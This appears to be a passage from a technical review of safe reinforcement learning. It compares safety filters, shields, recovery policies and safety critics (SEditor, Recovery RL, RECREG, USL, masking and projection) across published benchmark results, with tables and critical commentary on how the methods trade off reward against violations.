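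SEditor averaged a score of 1.10 over all 14 tasks, and Lagrangian SAC averaged 0.67. The other two Lagrangian methods averaged 0.11 and 0.04, and unconstrained SAC averaged 0.03 because it violated the constraints so often. In some tasks, SEditor succeeded about as often as unconstrained SAC with up to 200 times fewer violations.

Part of this lead came from faster learning. After 10 million training steps on the Safety Gym tasks, when both methods had stopped improving, SEditor scored 1.04 and Lagrangian SAC 0.89. On one example map, the Lagrangian policy stayed in a small region early in training because obstacles blocked its exploration, while SEditor soon found paths between them.

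In the racing task with obstacles, SEditor was the only method to meet the violation target, and it earned about 57 per cent of unconstrained SAC's return. Some of the 43 per cent shortfall may come from the constraint itself, since slowing down for obstacles takes time, but the experiment cannot separate this from return lost through imperfect learning.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SEditor that penalized the squared Euclidean distance between the proposed and executed actions instead of lost value. In Safety Gym, it did about as well as the original. In the racing tasks, its return was much lower, and on the track with obstacles it hardly improved during training.

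The size of the edits probably explains the difference. In a Safety Gym task examined by Yu and colleagues, most edits were close to zero, and for small changes distance can be a reasonable proxy for lost value. On the track with obstacles, many edits were as large as the range allowed. In one recorded moment, the task policy steered left towards an obstacle and the editor steered right. The two actions were far apart, but the critic gave them similar values. In another, the car was at the edge of the track, and a slight change in steering risked losing the next reward.

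SEditor meets its target violation rate only after it has learned which actions are dangerous, and then only on average. Even late in training, the rate sometimes rose above the target. At one violation per 2,000 steps, a robot may still hit something once every two full-length Safety Gym episodes.

### Switching to a learned recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy for reward alone and a recovery policy for safety alone. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy replaces the action entirely instead of modifying it, choosing one that lowers the critic's estimate.

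The critic and the recovery policy train on recorded violations before the robot starts its task, and continue to learn while it works. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the violations by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't have to show the task, so one set could serve several tasks in the same environment.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, and one task on a physical surgical robot, with three seeds. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out a red block without toppling its neighbours. The surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images.

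Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the surgical robot. The other methods often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations, so most of the advantage was in safety rather than reward. Violations also ended the episode, which gave the safer method more time to practise.

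Recovery RL rarely succeeded on the block task unless the task policy's training data recorded the proposed action instead of the executed one. This conflicts with what Krasowski and colleagues expected, that executed actions suit off-policy algorithms, because the task policy used SAC, which is off-policy. Performance also dropped sharply without training on recorded violations, although 1,000 recorded steps were enough. Stopping the updates during the task did much less harm.

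In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avoid the violation.

### Whose risk the critic measures

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy keeps proposing actions and the recovery policy replaces some of them. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this can make the certified set too small. Their method, RECREG, instead estimates the risk if the backup policy takes over immediately after the proposed action.

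Suppose the warehouse robot proposes to enter a narrow aisle. If the backup took over just inside, the robot would hit a shelf with probability 0.001. The task policy still steers badly, and the filter misses some of its errors, so under the combined system the robot would hit a shelf with probability 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01, Recovery RL would keep the robot out of the aisle and RECREG would let it in. Keeping it out could prolong the bad steering, because the task policy would get no practice in aisles.

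The backup is trained separately, and a violation counts the same in that training whether it happens after one step or a thousand. The certified set grows as the backup improves, and in the limit it contains every action after which some policy could stay within the allowed risk.

RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier. In the ColourBombV2 test environment, an agent that enters a square marked B must reach a square marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. RECREG adds an automaton to the state to track the agent's progress on such a rule. The ColourBombV2 rule needs 22 automaton states, which makes the learning problem 22 times as large.

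### Zero value for rejected actions

When RECREG rejects an action, it sets that action's value to zero. It learns the values of the other actions in the usual way:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)] if a passes the check, and 0 if it does not.

Goodall and Belardinelli introduced this rule because an inaccurate shield may let a dangerous but rewarding action through early in training, and the task policy may then keep proposing it. They argue that recording the proposed action, as in Recovery RL, does not solve the problem. This seems too strong, since each later override would train the critic on what actually follows from that proposal. The rule still corrects the error faster and stops the policy from relying on the backup.

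They prove that the learned values converge to the best ones achievable with only actions that pass the check. The proof requires that rewards are never negative. Otherwise, a rejected action valued at zero could rank above an allowed action valued at −5. One of their test environments, MediaStreaming, breaks this condition because the agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever it chooses the faster of two refill rates. Adding 1 to every reward would fix this without changing which policy is best, because all its episodes have the same length.

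The rule can also undervalue states in which every action fails the check. RECREG gives such a state a value of zero, even if the backup could bring the robot out of it in three steps and the robot could then earn a large reward. The task policy may therefore avoid a high-reward route that passes through the state.

### How strong the guarantee is

RECREG has three modes, which need different amounts of prior knowledge:

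- In **exact mode**, the designer supplies the transition probabilities. The safety guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- In **model-based mode**, the system estimates the transition probabilities by counting. The guarantee holds with high probability once it has enough data on every action in every state.
- In **model-free mode**, the system learns the backup's risk directly. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

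The model-based requirement is far out of reach in practice. Each action in each state needs a number of visits on the order of

(H/ε′)²·|S|·log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps the check looks ahead, ε′ is the permitted estimation error, δ is the permitted probability of a wrong estimate, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For BridgeCrossing, a grid world with 400 states and five actions, the experiment's settings give more than 400 billion visits for each pair of state and action. The look-ahead also has to be long enough to reveal every action that is too risky.

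To prove convergence in the two learned modes, Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that the system tries every action in every state infinitely often, but a shield is meant to prevent some of those trials. The backup can supply them by exploring randomly, though the system then has to take dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

### Spreading risk over time

Recovery RL's critic includes the risk of later proposals, so a single threshold can limit the total risk. RECREG's check leaves out later proposals, each of which can add risk. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give each step t its own threshold ε_t and prove that the total failure probability is at most ε if the thresholds add up to at most ε. After the task policy's last action, the backup fails with probability below that step's threshold, and the earlier thresholds bound the risk from the steps before it.

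Equal thresholds satisfy this condition but can be very restrictive. BridgeCrossing allows a total risk of 0.05 over 400 steps, or 0.000125 per step. Next to a lava square, the agent has a chance of up to about 0.01 of slipping into the lava. Equal thresholds would prevent it from ever walking there, although the total budget would cover five such steps.

RECREG can instead keep a running budget and subtract only the risk of a violation on the current step. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and an action carries an immediate risk of 0.01 and a later risk of 0.03 under the backup. RECREG subtracts only the immediate risk, which leaves about 0.04. Subtracting both would leave 0.01, even though the later risk has not yet been incurred and the next check will count it again.

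This running budget doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its thresholds can add up to much more than ε. The total risk can also exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability and no immediate risk. The backup would never fail in the first room and would fail with probability 0.09 in the second. The average is 0.045, so the action passes and the budget stays at 0.05. If the agent reaches the first room, the task policy can take a risk of almost 0.05. The total risk is then almost 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.07.

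ProbShield, the method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this by assigning a separate risk to each possible next state, as ProSh does. The policy then has to choose these risks along with its action, which makes learning harder.

### RECREG's results

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with Recovery RL and other methods in small environments, with ten random seeds each. They report that RECREG gave the more reliable trade-off and that Recovery RL replaced actions too cautiously. They show Recovery RL's scores in bar charts but leave them out of their tables.

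The thresholds favoured RECREG in this comparison. In BridgeCrossing, Recovery RL's threshold was 0.000125, the total limit divided by the number of steps, 400. Its critic already counts the risk of later steps, so this division made the filter much stricter than the requirement. Discounting loosens the filter, since a violation 100 steps ahead counts for only 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, but probably not by a factor of 400. The result therefore does not show how much of Recovery RL's caution comes from measuring the combined system's risk.

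The table below compares ProbShield with RECREG's three modes. Each cell gives the mean return, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

| Environment (required safety) | ProbShield | RECREG, exact | RECREG, model-based | RECREG, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming (0.96) | −26.0 (0.990) | −21.4 (0.951) | −22.9 (0.985) | −21.7 (0.961) |
| BridgeCrossing (0.95) | 0.93 (0.978) | 1.00 (1.000) | 1.00 (0.998) | 1.00 (0.998) |
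| ColourBombV2 (0.99) | 19.0 (0.985) | 26.3 (0.997) | 23.2 (0.996) | 26.5 (0.979) |
| MiniPacman (0.99) | 0.97 (0.993) | 1.00 (0.997) | 0.06 (0.984) | 0.91 (0.894) |

ProbShield and RECREG's exact mode are both given the transition probabilities, and RECREG had higher returns in all four environments. In ColourBombV2, it returned 26.3 against ProbShield's 19.0 and was also safer, so extra risk doesn't explain its lead. The difference might come from the learning algorithm, because RECREG used Q-learning and ProbShield used PPO. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its larger action space.

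In MediaStreaming, the two methods also seem to have had different failure limits. The published settings allow ProbShield a failure probability of 1 per cent, although the requirement permitted 4 per cent. ProbShield failed in 1.0 per cent of episodes and RECREG in 4.9 per cent, which is slightly above the permitted rate but within the margin of error.

MiniPacman gives the clearest evidence of how learning the safety estimate hurts performance. The agent has to collect one piece of food, worth a reward of 1, without ever meeting a ghost. With known dynamics, RECREG earned almost the full reward and was almost completely safe. With estimated dynamics, it earned 0.06. Since the first result shows that a safe policy can earn nearly all the reward, this loss comes from over-conservatism rather than from the constraint itself. The model-free version kept most of the reward but violated the constraint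 in about one episode in ten, when the requirement allowed one in a hundred.

MiniPacman has more than 8,000 states, and Goodall and Belardinelli report that most deviations from the safety target occurred in larger environments. In the other three environments, estimating the dynamics reduced reward little or not at all, except in ColourBombV2, where reward fell by about 3 points.

A version of RECREG for problems with camera images uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of its environment. In the submarine game Seaquest, under a rule about surfacing, hits and oxygen, this version scored 3,140 points, compared with 2,440 for unconstrained DreamerV3 and 706 for a Lagrangian version. The rule mostly coincides with good play, so obeying it loses little reward.

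In three Safety Gym tasks, RECREG earned lower returns than the Lagrangian version but had fewer violations. On CarGoal1, for example, RECREG had a return of 7.6 and a violation rate of 0.004, compared with 11.2 and 0.044 for the Lagrangian version. Some of the Lagrangian version's extra return may come from taking risks that RECREG avoided.

### Why safety critics err towards caution

Designers often bias a safety critic towards overestimating risk, because an underestimate can cause a crash while an overestimate only loses reward. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does this with training that raises the estimated failure probability for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the recorded data.

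An overestimate of risk can also be hard to correct, because a system that avoids an action its critic rates as dangerous collects no data showing that the action is safe. The system corrects an underestimate sooner, since it takes the action and observes the consequences.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe But Not Sorry* that a critic that overestimates risk everywhere also flattens the differences between actions, so the gradient no longer indicates which way leads to safety. If the estimated cost is 0.9 both beside an obstacle and two metres away, the policy gets no signal to move farther away.

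The Uncertain Safety Critic applies the most caution where its estimates are least certain. For each recorded state and action, it calculates a score u, which is high if a small change to that record would alter the critic a lot. The cautious part of the training is weighted by log(1 + u), doubled if the estimated cost is above average. A familiar, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, and an unfamiliar, high-cost action with u = 5 gets about 3.6. The method also revises the most uncertain estimates, using the costs of similar actions whose estimates are more certain.

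The table gives the mean reward per episode, followed by the mean cost.

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 (1.02) | 6.56 (1.03) | 6.55 (0.96) |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 (5.65) | 8.65 (5.28) | 8.84 (5.05) |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 (5.96) | 5.48 (5.57) | 6.38 (6.01) |
| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 (4.04) | 6.45 (6.49) | 7.69 (6.32) |
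| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 (3.18) | −1.53 (3.91) | 3.92 (3.20) |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 (0.32) | 4.13 (2.71) | 3.76 (0.20) |

The Uncertain Safety Critic earned more reward than the conservative critic in four of the six tasks and had a lower cost in five. It still exceeded the cost limit in four tasks, though only slightly in CarGoal2. Bethell and colleagues highlight a cost reduction of nearly 40 per cent in CarButton1, but this is relative to an agent with no safety constraint, and the conservative critic's cost in that task was even lower.

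These results only partly support the explanation that conservative critics lose reward by making agents too cautious. Agents trained with the conservative critic earned more reward than those trained with the ordinary one in four tasks, and clearly less only in FetchReach. In CarButton2 and HalfCheetah they also had much higher costs, so the conservative critic did not always make agents behave cautiously.

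The evidence about gradients is stronger. In CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of danger with the true one. The mean squared error of the gradient was 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. But the conservative critic was best at separating safe from unsafe areas overall, with an error of 0.04, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the other two.

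All these agents used a Lagrangian constraint and had no filter, so the experiments don't show how much reward a better critic would save in a system with overrides. Systems like Recovery RL use the critic's estimates both to trigger overrides and to train the recovery policy, so a flat critic could cause needless overrides and leave the recovery policy with little guidance.

Learned filters can also be too permissive. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that filters built on learned world models can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. Greater caution in uncertain regions also addresses this problem, but only if the system detects its own uncertainty.

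### Comparing returns when the guarantees differ

SEditor's safety target allows occasional collisions. If SEditor earned more reward than a verified filter on the same task, part of the difference could therefore be reward the filter loses by meeting a stricter constraint.

Violations during training also matter, and comparing only the final policies would leave them out. SEditor discovers hazards by running into them, and Recovery RL needs recordings of deliberate violations. This may be acceptable in a simulator or with a cheap robot, but a filter with a hard guarantee avoids such violations from the start.

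None of these experiments compares a learned correction with projection or a verified backup at the same violation rate and with the same learning algorithm. SEditor's ablation comes closest to isolating the effect of the correction, because both versions had the same target and training method. Its results support penalizing lost value when edits are large, but both versions used learned corrections, so the ablation doesn't show whether these earn more reward than computed ones.

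## Override methods compared in the same experiments

A few studies have each tested several kinds of override on the same tasks. Their rankings disagree, largely because the tasks, penalties and safety requirements differ from study to study.

### Replacement and projection behind one certified set

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two balancing tasks. In one, the agent had to hold a pendulum upright. In the other, a simulated quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite small random disturbances. For each task, they computed one certified set and used it for all three methods. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, the Q-learning method DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions.

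On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average across the five algorithms and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Subtracting a constant penalty for each override gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both methods. With the penalty, filtered agents earned more than the average unfiltered agent.

The table shows the mean reward on the quadrotor in 30 test episodes, followed by the intervention rate, for four of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

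| Override | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random safe action, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Backup policy | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| Backup policy, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
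| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| No filter | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

Without a penalty, the averages over these four algorithms are −0.22 for random replacement, −0.27 for the backup policy and −0.28 for projection. The order varies by algorithm, and with continuous PPO the backup policy did best of the three and random replacement worst. Masking earned −0.16 with TD3, the best result with that algorithm, but −0.43 with continuous PPO.

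Krasowski and colleagues attribute projection's weak results to its use of actions on the boundary of the safe action set. These actions often leave few safe options at the next step, as when the warehouse robot used up its spare metre. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the filter has almost no safe actions left to choose from. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so projection needed its own fallback.

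The form of the penalty may also have limited projection's performance. A constant penalty is the same for a proposal just outside the safe set as for one far away, so it gives the policy no information about which way to move. With SAC, the constant penalty reduced projection's intervention rate only from 52 to 49 per cent. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work by Markgraf and Althoff in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant ones.

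Results also depended on whether the algorithm learned from the proposed action or the executed one. With random replacement, continuous PPO had an intervention rate of 86 per cent when it learned from the executed action and 23 per cent when it learned from the proposed one. TD3, which is off-policy, did slightly better with the executed action (−0.18 against −0.19).

Three of the four unfiltered agents in the table had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent, so they had failed at the task as well as at safety, which makes the comparison with unfiltered agents less impressive. The fourth, discrete PPO, earned −0.11 with no violations. Discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty also earned −0.11, so an agent can earn at least that much with the filter on. If the discrete actions come from the same range as the continuous ones, continuous PPO with projection lost at least 0.20 in reward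 because it learned poorly.

### Masks that fit the safe actions

Masking had a handicap in this benchmark, because its centred box of verified actions excluded safe actions that the other methods allowed.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this restriction with three masks for convex sets. The simplest, the ray mask, executes

a′ = c + (d_safe / d_all)·(a − c),

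where c is the centre of the safe action set. The two distances run from c in the direction of the proposal a, d_safe to the boundary of the safe set and d_all to the edge of the whole action range.

The warehouse robot's safe accelerations range from −2 to −0.94 m/s², with a centre of −1.47. The ray mask turns a proposal of +2 into −0.94 and a proposal of 0 into about −1.25. No two proposals lead to the same action, so action aliasing cannot occur. The mask also changes some safe proposals, which violates the second condition in Oh and colleagues' definition of a perfect filter. But the policy can still reach every safe action, which is what their optimality argument depends on.

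The second mask lets the policy choose the coefficients of the vectors that span the safe set. The third sets the policy's probability to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Stolz and colleagues compared all three masks with random replacement and unrestricted PPO on four tasks, using 50 tuning trials for each mask on each task. All three masks learned faster than unrestricted PPO and ended with higher rewards.

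In the Seeker task, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, the masked agents succeeded, but the agent with random replacement reached the goal in none of the ten test runs shown. Stolz and colleagues link its drop in performance to the switch from random actions in training to deterministic ones in testing. This result reverses the earlier benchmark's ranking of replacement and masking, but only for PPO.

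Krasowski and colleagues also survey older comparisons, which have mixed results too. Brosowsky and others found that agents learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang found that a driving agent reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, but the masked agent had only three actions. Fisac and others argue that, in uncertain real environments, the action that leads furthest from danger performs better than the safe action nearest to the agent's choice.

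### Learned projection and learned recovery

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared methods that learn what is safe from experience. None has a certified set, and all of them can cause violations during training. The comparison included three kinds of override:

- **Safety Layer** projects the proposal onto the actions that a learned linear model of the immediate cost predicts to be safe.
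- **Recovery RL** hands control to a recovery policy when a critic's risk estimate is too high.
- **Unrolling Safety Layer (USL)**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, corrects the proposal in small steps.

USL first trains the task policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − κ·max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ),

where Q_c estimates the discounted future cost, δ is the limit on it and κ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. If a proposal still exceeds the limit, the layer repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers Q_c fastest. Each step changes the action by at most 0.05 in any component, and the layer takes up to 20 steps. The policy's own training leaves this correction out, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when training passes through a projection.

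Zhang and colleagues used δ = 0.1 throughout. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accurate critic, the layer would reject an action certain to cause a violation 100 steps later, because that violation would count as 0.37. But it could accept an action with a one-in-ten chance of an immediate violation.

Every method was built on TD3 and trained with five random seeds. The table gives the mean return on five of the six tasks, followed by the share of steps with a violation.

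| Task | Safety Layer | Recovery RL | USL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with a speed limit | 936 (12.7%) | 966 (15.1%) | 966 (0.6%) | 1,382 (95.3%) |
| Balancing a pole | 223 (7.0%) | 204 (0.1%) | 228 (0.0%) | 238 (12.9%) |
| Flying along a path | 206 (18.8%) | 229 (6.2%) | 242 (0.2%) | 249 (48.4%) |
| Pushing a cube | 0.55 (6.3%) | 0.89 (0.7%) | 0.96 (0.2%) | 0.16 (12.6%) |
| Driving in traffic | 0.73 (2.6%) | 0.78 (2.8%) | 0.73 (0.9%) | 0.80 (3.8%) |

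USL had the fewest violations of the three overrides in all five tasks, and another override clearly earned more reward only in driving. Zhang and colleagues attribute Safety Layer's violations to errors in its linear model and its failure to look beyond the next step. They attribute Recovery RL's violations to errors in its risk estimates. They also argue that recovery policies tend to be too cautious and that conflicts between the two policies can trap an agent near the boundary of the safe region.

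The pole task gives the best evidence of this caution. Recovery RL earned about 10 per cent less reward than USL, and since both had almost no violations, a difference in safety cannot explain a gap this large.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of USL separately. On the path-following task, the correction alone earned a return of 212 with violations on 0.62 per cent of steps, and the modified training alone earned 242 with violations on 0.49 per cent. Correcting a policy that had not learned to avoid danger therefore earned about 30 less at nearly equal safety. On the speed-limit task, the correction alone still left violations on 39 per cent of steps because the policy's proposed actions were too far from any safe action. The path-following results need some caution because the unconstrained violation rate is 24 per cent in this test but 48 per cent in the main comparison.

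Recovery RL took 1.2 times as long as unconstrained TD3 to choose an action, Safety Layer took 1.6 times as long, and USL took about five times as long. USL could still make 400 decisions per second.

### Known limits on actions

Kasaura and colleagues gave every method they tested the same known limits on actions. Every executed action obeyed these limits, so no method got a higher return by breaking them.

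The largest differences came from which actions were used to train the critic. With TD3 and projection, training on executed actions gave a return of 6,062 in the running task with the power limit, compared with 8,255 for proposed actions. In a walking task with two limits, the return was 856 with executed actions and 3,959 with proposed actions. As in the warehouse example, a critic trained only on executed actions has no data on the proposals that the filter rejects.

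This conflicts with the quadrotor benchmark, where TD3 learned about equally well from either action. Adding a penalty fixed the version that learned from executed actions in some of Kasaura and colleagues' tasks, but in the walking task with two limits it raised the return only to 931.

SAC with projection in the environment, trained on proposed actions, was among the three best methods under most of the limits. Radial squashing was less reliable. Combined with SAC, it earned −2.26 in a reaching task where projection in the environment earned 18.19. Kasaura and colleagues could not explain the difference.

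Two design choices favour some methods over others. Kasaura and colleagues used settings tuned for unconstrained TD3 and SAC, which suits methods that change the algorithm least. They also tested the best policy from each run instead of the last, so a method that learned well and then deteriorated was not penalised.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Jin and colleagues compared two shields that used the same safety check but replaced unsafe moves differently, in grid worlds that changed after training. One shield made the agent stop. The other predicted the effects of future overrides and chose the safe move with the highest estimated value.

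In the first world, new obstacles blocked the learned route. The stopping shield left the agent permanently stuck, while the predictive shield with a one-step horizon reached the goal by a path about 6 per cent longer than the shortest possible. In the second world, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The stopping shield waited and then took the shortest path, while the predictive shield again took a path about 6 per cent longer. Waiting would have been worse if the gate had opened much later.

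*CBF-RL* (2025) compares training methods rather than ways of choosing a substitute action. Its agents navigated among round obstacles after training with a barrier-function filter, a safety term in the reward, both or neither. Both groups trained with the filter learned quickly and stayed safe during training, but the group trained with only the filter did much worse once it was removed. The spacecraft agents in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments showed a similar drop.

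*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) challenges computed projection more directly. Its filter keeps the structure of an optimisation problem but learns the parameters by reinforcement learning, without a model of the system. It intervened less than the baselines and needed much less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. The paper also gives a condition under which the filter is provably safe, which does not yet cover uncertain dynamics.

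These results weaken the older ranking, which put replacement first. Masking can do better than random replacement if the mask fits the safe set, and Markgraf and colleagues found that suitable penalties and losses greatly improve projection. The best replacement action also depends on the task.

### The results side by side

The table gives one result from each study. Each cell lists values in the same order as the methods, and returns can be compared only within a row.

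| Study and task | Methods | Certified set | Guarantee | Return | Violations or interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, quadrotor, mean of four algorithms, no penalty | random replacement; backup; projection | same | hard | −0.22; −0.27; −0.28 | interventions on 11%; 23%; 43% of steps |
| Stolz and colleagues, Seeker | masks; random replacement | same safe actions | hard | solved; goal not reached in ten runs shown | no unsafe actions executed |
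| Zhang and colleagues, pole | Safety Layer; Recovery RL; USL | none | none | 223; 204; 228 | violations on 7.0%; 0.1%; 0.0% of steps |
| Kasaura and colleagues, running, TD3 | projection in environment; α-projection; radial squashing | same allowed actions | action limits only | 8,255; 9,165; 8,736 | no violations of the limits |
| Jin and colleagues, new obstacles | stopping; predictive shield | same | hard | stuck; path 6% too long | no violations |
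| Oh and colleagues, Circle | value-based filter; rollout-based filter | different | none; hard | lower; higher | some violations; none |
| Banerjee and colleagues, double-gates+ (DI) | backup; planner | same | hard | −0.9; 13.0 | 240; 24 overrides per episode |
| Markgraf and colleagues, quadrotor, TD3 | projection in environment; in policy | same | hard | −49.4; −66.3 | 194; 200 interventions per episode |
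| Yu and colleagues, 14 tasks | SEditor; Lagrangian SAC | none | average target only | score of 1.10; 0.67 | score includes violations |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, BridgeCrossing | ProbShield; RECREG (exact) | different | failure probability of at most 5% | 0.93; 1.00 | violations in 2.2%; 0% of episodes |

### Goals in the middle of the safe set

In a balancing task, the goal is well inside the certified set. Actions that move the quadrotor away from danger usually also move it towards its hovering point, so a backup policy that steadies the quadrotor does part of the task. A braking backup, however, does not help the warehouse robot get around its crate.

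Balancing tasks can also hide set loss. If a designer shrinks the certified set but leaves the hovering point and the starting positions inside it, the quadrotor may lose very little reward. Rabiee and Safari could observe set loss because they placed the highest reward outside the original certified set. The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how well agents learn behind a filter than of how much reward they would lose with a small certified set. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

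Navigation tasks alone are also not enough to rank the override methods. If Jin and colleagues had tested only the gate, stopping would have looked like the better override.

### Returns at different violation rates

In the sixth task used by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Safety Layer barely reduced how often the robot entered a hazard, with violations on 5.2 per cent of steps compared with 5.4 per cent for the unconstrained agent. It therefore lost almost no reward, earning 13.64 compared with the unconstrained agent's 13.65.

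On the pole, path and cube tasks, USL was clearly better than both other overrides because it earned more and had fewer violations. In driving, Recovery RL earned 0.05 more than USL, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty, but its share of steps with violations was about 2 percentage points higher. USL is therefore better in driving if avoiding each percentage point of violations is worth more than 0.025 in return.

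A combined score, such as the one in the SEditor experiments, sets the trade-off between reward and safety violations in advance. Halving the score when the violation rate is twice the permitted level might be too harsh for a robot vacuum cleaner and would be far too lenient for a car.

### What a low intervention rate means

Krasowski and colleagues report that a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward, but their quadrotor results include exceptions. With continuous PPO and a backup policy, the penalty reduced interventions from 27 to 8 per cent of steps, but the reward fell from −0.27 to −0.31. With TD3 and no penalty, random replacement intervened on more steps than the backup policy (12 per cent against 5 per cent) but earned a higher reward.

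An agent may avoid interventions only by giving up reward, as the retrained corridor robot did. The intervention rate also doesn't reflect the size of each correction, so a slight change in steering counts as much as an emergency stop.

Override rates for different methods may not measure the same thing. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues calculated the rate from the volume of the safe action set, because masking involves no separate proposed action to reject. This rate cannot be compared with the share of steps on which the other filters changed an action.

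### Holding the certified set fixed

None of the studies in the table compares a backup policy, projection and a learned correction using the same certified set. Krasowski and colleagues come closest, but they tested no learned correction. Zhang and colleagues compared learned versions of projection and recovery, but each method used its own estimate of what was safe, so a difference in their returns could come from the actions they ruled out, the substitutes they chose or the risks they missed. The same problem affects the learned filter in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, which may intervene less because it permits more actions.

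Such an experiment seems feasible. A network could suggest a substitute for each rejected action, and the verified filter could check the substitute and use its backup policy if the substitute failed. The learned correction would then have the same guarantee as the backup and projection. If each method also let every verified action through unchanged, any difference after training would be learning loss, as in the comparison by Banerjee and colleagues.

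In a small grid world, the experimenter could also calculate the best safe return and the best return the filter allows. The difference between them is the set loss. Jin and colleagues did part of this when they compared each path with the shortest possible one. Nobody has calculated the best safe return for the quadrotor and driving tasks, so those experiments can rank the methods without showing how much avoidable loss remains in the best of them.
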